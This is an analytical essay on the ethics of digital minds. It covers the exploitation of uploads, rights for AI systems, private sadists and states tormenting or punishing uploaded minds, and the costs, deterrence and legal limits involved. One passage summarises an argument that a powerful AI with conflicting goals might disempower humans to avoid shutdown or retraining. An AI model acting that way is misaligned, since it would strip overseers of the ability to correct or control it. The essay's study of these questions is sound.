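The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people to order at the press of a button. He argues that we may use it to make people who want above all to serve us, and that doing so wouldn't mistreat them. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody can make Emma this way, because engineers can't write in her values directly and have to train them. They also doubt that using the machine would be permissible, since someone made to serve might lack self-respect and might never get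 the chance to reconsider what she wants.

Their argument is strongest when the training hurts. Anyone who thinks only experiences matter would have no objection left if a company found a painless way to make contented workers. Hiring an upload who already liked assessing claims would avoid part of the problem, since no company manufactured her tastes. Her host would still wrong her if it refused to let her stop.

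Competition might well favour such workers, who need neither threats nor wages. Competition could then remove most of the suffering from digital work without ending the exploitation.

### Contracts and property

Emma is in trouble partly because she can't own anything, refuse a job or leave. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their main concern is human safety, and their argument doesn't depend on the AI being conscious.

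"AI Rights for Human Safety" considers a powerful AI whose goals conflict with ours. People might switch it off or retrain it, and it might try to disempower them first. In an example with invented numbers, peace is worth 2 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. If the two sides can trade, and trade is worth another 2 to each while peace lasts, then peace is worth 4 and attacking a peaceful partner still gets only 3. Each side would still attack if it expected an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. But the AI can trade only if it can own what it earns and hold people to their promises.

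Such rights could make it profitable to treat Gerda well. If she kept the $2,000 a month her work sells for, paid $500 for her computer and could move whenever she liked, a host that never let her rest would lose her as a tenant. But if wages fell as far as Hanson expects, she would have almost no money left to move.

The rights would do much less for a mind whose wants the company can choose. If the law made companies bargain with their models, a company could save money by training a model to want nothing and willingly sell a year's work for a cent. Salib and Goldstein have in mind AI systems whose goals their makers failed to control, and those systems would demand more.

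Somebody would also have to decide who owns the money. Anthropic notes that Claude can run as many instances at once. If the instances shared one bank account, one could sign a contract for a year of dull work that another would have to do. If each had its own account, every new copy would start with no money and have to pay for the computer it runs on.

The right to sue could make mistreatment expensive for a company with money to lose, but only if whoever controlled the mind let it contact a lawyer.

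## Cruelty for pleasure: an owner with a spare computer

Unlike the man with the grudge, who wants to hurt Gerda in particular, someone who simply enjoys cruelty could use any upload. They wouldn't care what its work sold for or whether a relative would pay a ransom, because tormenting it would be a hobby, which they would only need to be able to afford.

In an online discussion of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a poster argued that, given enough time, a copy of almost everyone will end up with a sadist, with no guarantee of ever getting out. The poster reasoned that an uploaded mind could last indefinitely, that people could copy and steal it because it is software, and that some sadists have power, then asked other people to find the mistake. One sadist could also have many victims, because tormenting copies is what programmers call an "embarrassingly parallel" job, meaning that a computer can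 split it into pieces that run side by side without coordinating.

A small risk adds up over a long life, as it would for Gerda if she ran slowly for a century. If the risk of capture is one in 100,000 each year, an upload has a 63% chance of being captured within 100,000 years. But this assumes that the risk stays constant. If it starts at one in 1,000 and falls by 1% every year, the total chance of capture stays below 10%, however long the upload lives.

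Risks like this have fallen before. In times of tribal warfare, people faced a real chance of capture and enslavement, and in much of the world that chance is now tiny. The poster's reasoning would also apply to people who stopped ageing but kept their bodies, since a kidnapper would get to them eventually, and few people think this is a reason not to cure ageing. Uploads are in more danger than these people, though, because a thief can copy an upload and leave the original where it was, so nobody may notice.

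### A small share of a large number

Hanson replied to the poster that torture isn't usually profitable, so most of what uploads experience won't be torture. A few rich sadists might pay for a lot of it, but it would still be a small fraction of all experience. He added that anyone who objects to the total amount of torture, rather than the fraction, should object to any growing future and want to end civilization.

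He is probably right about the fraction. Suppose one computer owner in 1,000 spends 1% of their computing on tormenting uploads for fun. If these owners are as rich as everyone else, torment makes up one part in 100,000 of all experience. If they are ten times as rich, it makes up one part in 10,000. Profit discourages this kind of cruelty, unlike the cruelty on a chicken farm, because a sadist spends money on victims while competitors can invest theirs.

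In a world of a trillion uploads, however, one in 100,000 is ten million people. The poster answered that the happiness of other uploads, even other copies of oneself, would be little comfort to a copy in torment. The poster also pointed out that if only the ratio mattered, we could make up for hunger in poor countries by giving rich Americans more pleasure, even though the hungry would be just as hungry.

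This is a good objection, and Hanson's choice between judging by ratios and ending civilization leaves out the most common view, which is that people can care about the number of victims and still want civilization to grow. People who are troubled that a large city has more murders than a village hire police, and they can still want the city to grow. Hanson's ratio does help in judging whether a world with uploads would be good on balance. People who believe that enough happiness can outweigh torment will find it reassuring. Others think that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture, and for them one part in 100,000 is still far too much.

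### Killing people to spare them

The poster concluded that, if uploading is coming, the kindest thing would be to destroy people's brains before anyone can scan them. The poster asked to be talked out of this view, and several people argued against it.

The simplest reply was that nobody has the right to decide which risks other people take. Someone who dreads being uploaded can refuse to be scanned, but can't make that choice for anyone else. One commenter objected that the poster had counted only the bad outcomes, while most uploads might be glad of their lives. Another pointed out that the same reasoning would justify killing people in a refugee camp because their lives were likely to be hard, which almost everyone would recognise as monstrous.

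The plan would also fail to achieve its own aim. A killer would soon be in prison, having prevented almost nothing, and the public would associate concern about digital suffering with murder. People trying to pass laws against tormenting uploads would find it much harder to get others to listen. If the danger is as large as the poster thinks, that is a reason to work on those laws and on keeping the files safe.

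### The electricity bill

The poster compared cruelty to leaving a light bulb on out of spite, to show how cheap it might become. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and the poster took this as a design goal for the computers that will run uploads. The poster estimated that the electricity an American household uses in a month, about 900 kilowatt-hours, would run a mind for a hundred years.

The right answer is about five years. Twenty watts for a year is 175 kilowatt-hours, and 900 divided by 175 is a little over five. The household's supply could keep about 60 minds running at once. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because one mind would cost $32 a year at 18 cents a kilowatt-hour.

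No existing computer comes close to running a human mind on 20 watts, and nobody knows how much computing an upload would need. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes $10^{16}$ operations a second and $10^{15}$ bytes of memory as one brain's worth, but warns that this is a rough yardstick, not a recipe for reproducing a mind. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) says he once used $10^{22}$ to $10^{25}$ operations a second to be safe, and warns that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

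Subject to that warning, the table shows the cost using Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers. The B200 can perform about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts. The table adds an in-between case of $10^{18}$ operations a second, and assumes a price of $35,000 a chip and the same 18 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Operations a second | Power | Electricity per year | Chips | Who could pay for one upload |
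|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, on a future 20-watt computer | 20 W | $32 | – | Almost anyone |
| $10^{16}$ | 4.4 kW | $7,000 | 5, for $175,000 | Someone who could buy a second home |
| $10^{18}$ | 440 kW | $700,000 | 440, for about $16 million | A very rich person or a company |
| $10^{22}$ | 4.4 GW | $7 billion | 4.4 million, for about $155 billion | A few governments and technology companies |
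| $10^{25}$ | 4.4 TW | $7 trillion | 4.4 billion | Nobody, since the world doesn't generate that much electricity |

These figures are too low for a real machine because they leave out cooling and assume the chips always work at full speed. Memory could be an even bigger expense. On this estimate, five B200s could do the arithmetic for one upload, but each holds only about 190 billion bytes, so keeping $10^{15}$ bytes on the chips would take more than 5,000 of them and cost over $180 million. Even the cheapest upload on 2026 hardware would probably be too expensive for a private sadist who wasn't extremely rich.

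The high price may not last. In 2016 Sandberg estimated that a graphics chip used about a billionth of a joule per operation, or somewhat less. By its specifications, the B200 uses around 2,000 times less, though part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. Cutting power use from 4.4 kilowatts to 20 watts would require another 220-fold improvement in efficiency. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which is far from certain, that would take about twenty years.

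High computing costs would protect uploads mainly while there were very few of them. Employers will use uploads on a large scale only once an upload costs less to run than a human worker costs to hire, and by then people with good salaries could afford to run one too. At Gerda's $500 a month, keeping a victim would cost about as much as keeping a horse. At the $10 a year in Hanson's example of minimum wages, a teenager could pay for one out of pocket money.

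### Bugs in a coffee grinder

Running costs don't matter if hardly anyone wants to torment an upload. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake, whether or not one enjoys it. This excludes many people who enjoy violent games. They want a character who screams convincingly, and a program that feels nothing can play that part far more cheaply than an upload. Only somebody who wants the pain to be real has a reason to pay extra for a mind. An owner who shares Caplan's view that uploads feel nothing might still torment one without realizing it, if a stolen upload were the most convincing character available.

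Psychologists can't let people torture each other, so they study cruelty with substitutes. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Those who chose to kill were given a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the grinder made a convincing crunching sound.

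About 27% of the students chose to kill bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't. The 27% can't be taken as the share of sadists, because the researchers deliberately offered no neutral or pleasant job, and some of these students may simply have hated the idea of cleaning toilets.

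Their second experiment is closer to the case of an owner who pays for the computer. Another 71 students played a reaction game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent, who didn't really exist, always chose not to blast them. Before each blast, 39 of the students had to count how often a particular letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense. Of these 39, those with higher sadism scores did this dull work more often.

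Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person, but the evidence for "only" is thin. When they controlled for psychopathy and related traits, the link with sadism had a p-value of 0.08, which means that a link at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in twelve if sadism made no difference. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* describes a newer study that used both the grinder and the noise, this time with an actor in a recorded video as the victim. The study adds evidence that some people enjoy such tasks, but it too measures a few minutes of petty cruelty.

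Someone tormenting an upload would do it through a screen, and that distance might make cruelty easier. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, had students use a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds. Everyone had to kill at least two. Among the 205 students who believed the trick, those in the same room as the machine killed an average of 4.4 beyond the required two, and those who watched by video link killed 5.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The students on the video link felt less bad about it, scoring 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.9 for those in the room. An earlier study with the same machine found more killing at a distance but no clear difference in feeling.

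*Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a research review, describes an experiment in which people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. Uploads resemble us far more than pill bugs do, so this effect should help protect them. But a controller can choose how an upload looks and sounds, and could make it seem less like us by giving it a cartoon body and a silly voice.

### Burning a stranger's money

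Economists have studied nastiness in experiments where people lose real money. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paired 40 Dutch students anonymously and paid them to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, at no cost and for no financial gain. In one version, students could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the other, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so students usually couldn't tell who was to blame.

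People made destructive decisions 8.5% of the time when their partner could see what they did, and 39.4% of the time when random losses could hide it. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the lower rate to fear of retaliation rather than kindness, because similar students did much more damage when they could hide it.

Later experiments have mostly found people less nasty than that, though still nasty. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this work. In one version, where people played only once and had to pay to do damage, 25.8% destroyed money secretly and 10% did so openly. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found destruction in about 30% of cases. In the games most like Abbink and Sadrieh's, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do it. People were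 also less destructive when they were observed.

Many of these players were probably afraid and not cruel. In the one-off game, more than half of those who destroyed money under cover expected their partner to do the same to them. An upload in a sadist's computer can't strike first, so the experiments that tell us most are the ones in which the victim is helpless. Jeon and Mago report four of them:

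| Experiment with a helpless victim | Share who did harm |
|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | 4% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | about 11% |
| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | 15.5% |

In the first two studies, players of the same game destroyed a great deal once both could attack. About half of the players struck first in Simunovic's game, and the rate reached 77.8% in Abbink and de Haan's. Most people who do harm in these games seem to be protecting themselves, but a minority do it with nothing to fear.

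Even that minority may be acting partly out of boredom. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which people destroyed much less when they had something else to do. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) found lower rates of destruction when people could help the stranger as well as harm them, and warn that the standard game may exaggerate how many people want to be destructive.

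Bauer and colleagues also found that people can be more willing to harm others when they act in a group. In an experiment with 795 Slovak students, 4% paid to reduce a stranger's earnings when they decided alone. The share rose to 13% when students were in groups of three and one member's decision, picked secretly at random, counted for the whole group. It was 7% when members could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to talk it over and agree. The effect of hiding within a group also appeared in a sample of more than 4,000 Slovak adults. This suggests that a shared server, where dozens of anonymous users voted on what to do to an upload, might attract people who would never torment one alone.

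Taking a few coins from a stranger is very far from torture, so the share of people who would torment an upload is surely much smaller than any of these percentages. But a study of a few hundred students can't detect a trait that one person in 100,000 has, and among eight billion people that would be 80,000. If each of them used a household's worth of electricity to run 60 uploads, there would be 4.8 million victims. Today a sadist who wants to hold 60 prisoners needs a building, food, guards and a way to stop the police looking for them. With uploads, the number of victims would depend much less on how many sadists there were and much more on how many minds each could run.

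A sadist with no particular victim in mind would also take whichever file was easiest to get. Better security for Gerda's file would protect her, but it might not reduce the number of victims if anybody could download a scan like Acevedo's.

### A ruler with a data centre

One head of state with a gigawatt data centre might do more harm than all 80,000 of these private sadists together. At 20 watts per upload, the data centre could run 50 million uploads, about ten times as many as the sadists could. Even on 2026 chips, it could run about 225,000 if $10^{16}$ operations a second were enough for each upload and memory were not a limit.

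In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people who would do such things often rise to power. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered that the executions of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 be filmed. His minister Albert Speer, who is not always a reliable witness, said Hitler watched the film again and again.

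Althaus and Baumann ask us to imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading and an advanced AI that obeyed them. The dictator could be uploaded and never die, and if he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. Death has so far limited how long a dictator could rule. After Stalin and Mao died in office, their successors soon released many of their prisoners.

It is harder to show that a ruler's personality causes atrocities. Althaus and Baumann concede that political instability and extreme ideology may matter more, and that historians may be quicker to see cruelty in the character of leaders who did great harm. They reply that some autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used their power much better than others. That is reasonable evidence that character matters in a dictatorship, but little evidence about sadism specifically. Most of the people who died under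 Stalin and Mao starved, died in camps or were shot, and the rulers never saw them. A ruler who wanted labour or obedience might cause far more suffering than one who enjoyed inflicting pain, unless the sadist could multiply his victims by copying them.

Cruel rulers are also hard to screen out. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychologists mostly diagnose malevolent people who have already committed crimes or sought treatment, whereas the most dangerous have enough self-control to avoid both. Malevolent people can also lie on questionnaires, so Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures that people can't fake, perhaps starting with what former colleagues say about a candidate. Former colleagues can lie too, however, especially if they fear or hope for favors from someone who may soon run the country.

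Uploading itself may appeal to such people. *The dark path to eternal life* found that people with more Machiavellian personalities looked more favourably on it, though people with more psychopathic personalities did not. Wanting to live as an upload is also very different from wanting to hurt one.

### Finding one upload in a private house

The experiments with money suggest that a fair chance of being caught would deter many casual abusers. Uploads can't retaliate, so someone else would have to find them and punish whoever held them.

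From the outside, a computer running a tormented mind looks like any other computer. Electricity use might give it away at first. Police have found indoor cannabis farms that way, and a machine that drew 4.4 kilowatts continuously would roughly quadruple a household's bill. More efficient hardware would make the abuse both more affordable and harder to detect, because an upload running on 20 watts would use about as much electricity as a lamp.

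The size of the file could hinder theft for longer. If an upload fills $10^{15}$ bytes, copying it over a gigabit internet connection would take about three months, and a host that watched its network should notice. A thief inside the building could instead copy it onto about 35 of the largest portable drives. Hosts could guard against both, and police could concentrate on the people who sell stolen files, much as they do with other illegal recordings. These measures wouldn't catch a sadist who already had a file or who had scanned somebody himself.

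The remaining option is to search people's computers. Inspectors could do this in person, or the law could require chips to report when they run a mind. Even a very accurate detector could flag far more innocent households than guilty ones. Suppose it detects every tormented upload and wrongly flags only one innocent household in 1,000. If one household in 100,000 is guilty, a search of 100 million households would find 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag about 100,000 innocent households. The police would need some further check before raiding any homes, and each check would expose more of what people keep on their computers.

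Uploads would have the most to lose from such searches. An inspector who reads a human's hard drive sees letters and photographs, but one who could read everything on the computer an upload runs on could read its thoughts. The encryption that might let Gerda's brother protect her from her host would also keep inspectors out. Banning it to find a few thousand victims would make millions of other uploads easier to spy on and steal.

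A narrower kind of inspection would do less damage. A sealed program on each large computer could check whether a mind was running and whether it could contact the outside world, and report only yes or no. If an upload could call for help, inspectors wouldn't need to read its mind. The owner might still frighten it into silence or connect it to a fake helpline, so the program would have to make the call itself and let the upload speak to a real person in private. The program would also have to withstand owners determined to break it, and so far people have broken most of the locks that manufacturers put on games consoles and phones.

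Someone must also write the program and decide what counts as a mind. A government that could inspect every computer could find the sadist with sixty victims in a spare room. But if a ruler of the sort Althaus and Baumann describe controlled that government, the same system would let him locate every upload in the country, and he would exempt his own data centre from inspection.

Campaigning for such laws might give people ideas by publicizing sadism, according to *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*. This risk seems small for private cruelty, because millions of people have already seen "USS Callister", a 2017 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a programmer makes conscious digital copies of his colleagues and torments them on a computer at home.

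## Punishment: sentences served by uploads

Suppose the police catch the man with the grudge, and a court finds that he tormented a stolen copy of Gerda for what she experienced as fifty years. He is seventy and won't live long enough to serve a fifty-year sentence. Some people will want the state to scan his brain and make his upload serve the sentence. They may want this because they think he deserves it, not because they are sadists.

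A state could torment uploads openly and legally, using tax money, for as long as the sentence lasted. Private tormentors have to hide what they do and fund it themselves, and they stop when they die or lose interest. The same police who would rescue uploads from a sadist would hand them over to the state for punishment, and the officials in charge could believe they had done justice.

### A thousand years in eight and a half hours

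In August 2013 a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved and beaten. In *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate". She assumed that the couple deserved retribution, meaning punishment for its own sake and not to prevent further crimes, and considered how technology might make their punishment more severe.

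Doctors could prolong prisoners' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries. Prisons could use research on the perception of time to make sentences seem longer. With robot guards, prisons would no longer need to keep prisoners content to protect staff. A state could also upload a convict and run the upload a million times faster than a brain, so that it served 1,000 years in about eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow several centuries of rehabilitation.

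Roache thought this would obviously be cheaper than keeping somebody's body alive in prison for 1,000 years, and that is probably true. At Gerda's running cost, the computing for 1,000 years would come to $6 million at any speed. Running the sentence faster would mainly save the wages of the people looking after the machine. The electricity for the whole sentence would cost about $32,000 on the 20-watt computer that might exist one day.

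She doubted that anyone would ever practise this, because nobody knows whether scanning a brain would move the person into the computer, copy them or kill them. If scanning only makes a copy, the state would punish someone who remembers the crime but didn't commit it. Copying also makes it hard to work out a proportionate sentence. If a state runs ten uploads of one murderer for thirty years each, it has imposed either 300 years on one guilty person or thirty years on each of ten people, at least nine of whom killed nobody.

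Many readers thought Roache was recommending all this. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, another post on the Practical Ethics blog, referred to her "approbation" of such technology. Roache replied in *The future of punishment* in March 2014 that she endorsed none of the methods and had raised them to find out what makes a punishment inhumane. She accepted a reader's complaint that her first post had been emotional and one-sided. She was undecided about how far retribution justifies punishment, though she was sure it wasn't the only legitimate aim. She did not want to make punishments harsher, but suspected that as technology advanced "somebody might make a case for it".

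A reader of the first post objected that making punishment harsher doesn't require new technology. Whips, racks and starvation diets would already do that, the reader argued, and Britain doesn't use them because it thinks a state shouldn't inflict that much suffering on anyone, whatever they did. Roache replied that there might be room for punishments that are harsher than a British prison but still humane.

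Torture can inflict extreme pain without uploading, but it cannot make a sentence last longer than a human life. People also accept long sentences more easily than other kinds of severe punishment. In an interview with Aeon, which Gizmodo excerpted, Roache wondered whether we consider imprisonment humane only because we grew up with it. A government that would never build a torture chamber might still keep an upload in an ordinary virtual cell for 1,000 years, because each day would look like a day in a normal prison.

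The poster who feared that sadists would eventually capture almost everyone also suggested that American states with the death penalty might add a simulation to it. Punishment after death has a precedent in Britain, although the dead could not feel it as an upload would. Under an act of 1751, judges had to order that the bodies of executed murderers be dissected or hung in chains.

### What a year in prison costs

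American taxpayers already pay a great deal to confine people. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Annual Determination of Average Cost of Incarceration Fee (COIF)* (2025) gives an average cost of $47,162 per federal prisoner in fiscal year 2024. State governments spent a median of $60,989 per prisoner in 2023, according to USAFacts' *How much do states spend on housing prisoners?* Mississippi spent just under $20,000 and Massachusetts spent $284,976.

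*California’s Annual Average Cost to Incarcerate a Person*, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, breaks down the state's 2025–26 budget by purpose, so readers can see what an uploaded prisoner would not need.

| Purpose | Cost per prisoner | Would an upload need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | $52,194 | No guards, but somebody has to protect the file |
| Health care | $41,834 | No |
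| Buildings and records | $11,747 | A computer and its upkeep instead |
| Administration | $10,814 | Some |
| Food, clothing and other support | $5,709 | Hardly any |
| Rehabilitation | $4,761 | Only if the state wants it |
| Miscellaneous | $728 | Perhaps |
| Total | $127,788 | |

Security, health care and support make up nearly four-fifths of the total. Gerda costs $6,000 a year to run, about an eighth of what the federal government spends on a prisoner, so a thirty-year sentence would cost $180,000 instead of $1.4 million. State governments spent $63.6 billion on a little over a million prisoners in 2023. That would pay for a year of running about 10.6 million uploads at Gerda's running cost, or two billion if each used $32 of electricity a year and the computers cost nothing.

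States might not use that capacity, because cost only loosely limits how many people they imprison now. Kang-Brown and Wagner (2026) report in *Following the Money of Mass Incarceration 2026* that American spending on prisons, jails, probation and parole rose by 27% between 2017 and 2025, while the number of people under these systems fell by 15%. Inflation was about 31%, so real spending fell slightly, but by much less than the number of people. Almost half of the money pays staff, who sometimes lobby against reform. Uploaded prisoners would have few guards, so fewer jobs would depend on keeping them locked up.

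Cost probably matters more at the end of a long sentence. Old prisoners need expensive medical care, which gives states a reason to release some of them early, and death ends even the harshest sentence. An upload would not age, so imprisoning it would cost no more in the last century of its sentence than in the first.

A state that only wanted to protect the public could keep an uploaded prisoner paused. The state would need to run the upload only if it wanted the prisoner to experience something, such as rehabilitation or suffering. Human prisons mix these purposes because a person who is locked up also has to live through the years in prison.

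Poor conditions would also be harder to excuse in a virtual prison. A government that runs filthy, crowded physical prisons can say it lacks the money to improve them. The California Legislative Analyst's Office attributes much of the rise in the state's prison costs to court orders, particularly about health care, and to staff pay. But a virtual cell with a window and a library would cost about the same as one without them, so an uploaded prisoner's misery would usually be deliberate harm in Baumann's sense.

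### Paying to see people punished

People will spend their own money to punish strangers. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student could keep some money or contribute it to a project that benefited the whole group, and could then pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round, so a student who punished a freeloader never met that person again and gained nothing from it. Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and most of the punishment fell on people who had contributed less than average.

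This shows that people will punish at a loss, as a state would if it ran uploads that earned nothing. It doesn't show that they want anyone to suffer for long. The students took small sums from people who had just let them down, and the punishments did some good by raising contributions. Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006) varied the price of punishment in a similar game and found that people bought less of it when it cost more, so cheap computing might lead to more punishment.

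*Punishment after Life* (2024) comes closer to the case of uploads, because it describes what Americans think of sentences that no human could finish. Courts already pass such sentences. The man who murdered 23 people in El Paso in 2019, for example, received 90 consecutive life sentences. In the first experiment, 130 students chose a sentence for a 50-year-old man who had tried to murder two children. Half chose a term between 10 and 50 years. The other half added a second term to a first one, so he would be between 110 and 150 years old before he could leave prison.

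The students in the second group chose an average of 16 years more than the minimum, even though the offender would be dead either way and they had heard four reasons for leniency, such as his remorse and a brain injury. Those reasons took about six years off his sentence, nearly as much as the seven years the other group took off when he might live to benefit. The second group seems to have treated the years after his death as if he would serve them.

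In a second experiment, 182 adults voted on an imaginary ballot measure to allow consecutive life sentences, and 73% voted for it. Telling half of them that the change would cost taxpayers $10 million made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that people would pay any price for punishment. In a state of six million people, $10 million is less than $2 each, none of the participants had to pay it, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

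Consecutive life sentences are a more serious worry than the cost. Today a second life sentence is a gesture that adds no expense or suffering. If a state could upload prisoners, it could make them serve the second sentence without a court having to impose a harsher one. A reader made a similar point to Roache about life extension, which would make a 1,000-year sentence, now just a way of saying "life", last 1,000 years.

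People can support long sentences without mainly wanting offenders to suffer. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, tested the legal philosopher Michael Moore's claim that most people, on reflection, think deserved suffering is enough to justify punishment. They asked about 900 people online to name the most important aim of punishment in their own words, and 35% mentioned deterrence, 32% rehabilitation and only 12% suffering. When respondents ranked five aims, 24% put giving offenders what they deserve first, fewer than chose deterrence or rehabilitation. But when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it does nobody any good, 70% answered on the "yes" side of the scale.

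The same people also read about a rapist who served ten years in prison and would never be dangerous again, and rated from 0 to 10 how far this had achieved justice. Some read that he was very happy in prison and others that he was very unhappy. Unhappiness raised the rating by about 0.6 points. The rating rose by 1.2 points if he apologized to the victim and asked to work for a charity that helps abused women.

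If those results apply to uploads, many voters would be more satisfied with a prisoner who had changed than with one who was miserable. That is fairly hopeful, but a state could abuse it. It could run a hundred copies of a prisoner through different treatments, keep the one that wrote the most moving letter and delete the rest. Roache asks whether remorse caused by a drug would be as good as spontaneous remorse, and the same question applies to remorse that officials produced by trial and error.

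### Who would build a hell

The most alarming evidence comes from a survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that blames fanaticism for most deaths from mass violence since 1800. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. To count as supporters of eternal torment, people had to give three answers in different parts of the survey:

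- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- Asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, they chose "Forever".
- They said that at least 1% of everyone in the world deserves unbearable pain forever.

Between 11% and 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support extended beyond religious countries, since most Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics. Agreement with the statement about hell correlated with sadism at only 0.25, so most of this attitude seems to be something other than sadism.

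People paid to fill in online surveys often answer carelessly, and readers of the essay argued about how much that had distorted the results. One reader noticed that a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. One of the researchers replied that this figure came from the unfiltered data and was 10% among people who passed the checks. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the filtered Chinese answers were probably also less reliable than the American ones.

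Random clicking can't explain the main result. Three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreeing about hell, and "Forever" was one of eleven choices, so someone clicking at random would give both answers about 4% of the time. People who always chose the most extreme answer would be a bigger problem, but the filter removed many of them by excluding, for example, anyone who said both that 100% of people deserve very happy lives and that 100% deserve eternal pain.

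A harder problem is that people can pay attention and still not mean what they say. The researchers suggest that some participants read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" In Pakistan, 51% agreed about hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever" and only 10.5% gave all three answers. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks. The samples also weren't representative of their countries, so the ranking of the six countries means little.

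Given these caveats, the true figure could be 15% or 2%. Hardly any respondents had to imagine a particular person screaming, and many would surely change their minds if they did. In most democracies, 15% of voters could not pass a law to create a hell. They could still support a politician who promised to upload a few notorious child murderers, and many people who would never vote for a hell might support that politician too.

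Harsh punishments can then spread. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a reply to Roache's first post, warned that states soon apply methods meant for the worst offenders to anyone without the power to avoid them. For example, many American states first collected DNA for police databases from people convicted of sex crimes or murder, and later extended this to people whom the police had only arrested. But the spread isn't inevitable. England could hang people for more than 200 offences around 1800 and has since abolished the death penalty, though this took well over a century.

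### What courts would stop

Existing law in most democracies would probably prohibit the cruellest punishments of uploads, if it applied to uploads at all. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Supreme Court held that guards in Alabama had violated it by handcuffing a prisoner to a post in the sun for seven hours. If the amendment covered uploads, burning one in simulated fire would violate it too.

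American courts are much less strict about the length of a sentence. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a man with earlier convictions who had stolen three golf clubs. Courts might therefore allow 1,000 years in a plain virtual cell, even though they would strike down an hour of simulated fire. The Thirteenth Amendment, which did not prevent convict leasing, might also let a state make uploaded prisoners work.

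Europe protects prisoners from endless sentences more firmly. In *Vinter v. United Kingdom*, decided a few weeks before Roache's first post, the European Court of Human Rights held that life prisoners must have some prospect of release and a way to have their sentences reviewed. It noted wide support for a first review within 25 years. If those years were counted as the prisoner experiences them, an upload running a million times faster than a brain would be due a review within thirteen minutes.

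Speed would make most other safeguards ineffective too. If a prison doctor took one minute to answer an upload's call for help, the upload would wait almost two subjective years. If a court took a day to hear its appeal against a 1,000-year sentence, the ruling would come about 1,700 subjective years after the sentence had ended. Legal limits on punishment work only if someone outside the prison has time to act, so a law that let states imprison uploads would at least need to forbid running them faster than their human supervisors.

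The United Nations Convention against Torture, which most countries have joined, forbids officials to inflict severe pain or suffering on a person as a punishment. But its definition of torture excludes pain that comes only from "lawful sanctions". UN experts say a government can't escape the ban by legalizing torture, though a government might argue otherwise.

It also isn't clear that an upload would count as a person. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to order a zoo to release an elephant called Happy, because habeas corpus, the procedure her lawyers had used, protects human beings. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. The legislators weren't thinking of uploads, but a judge might decide that an upload is a computer program and apply those laws to it.

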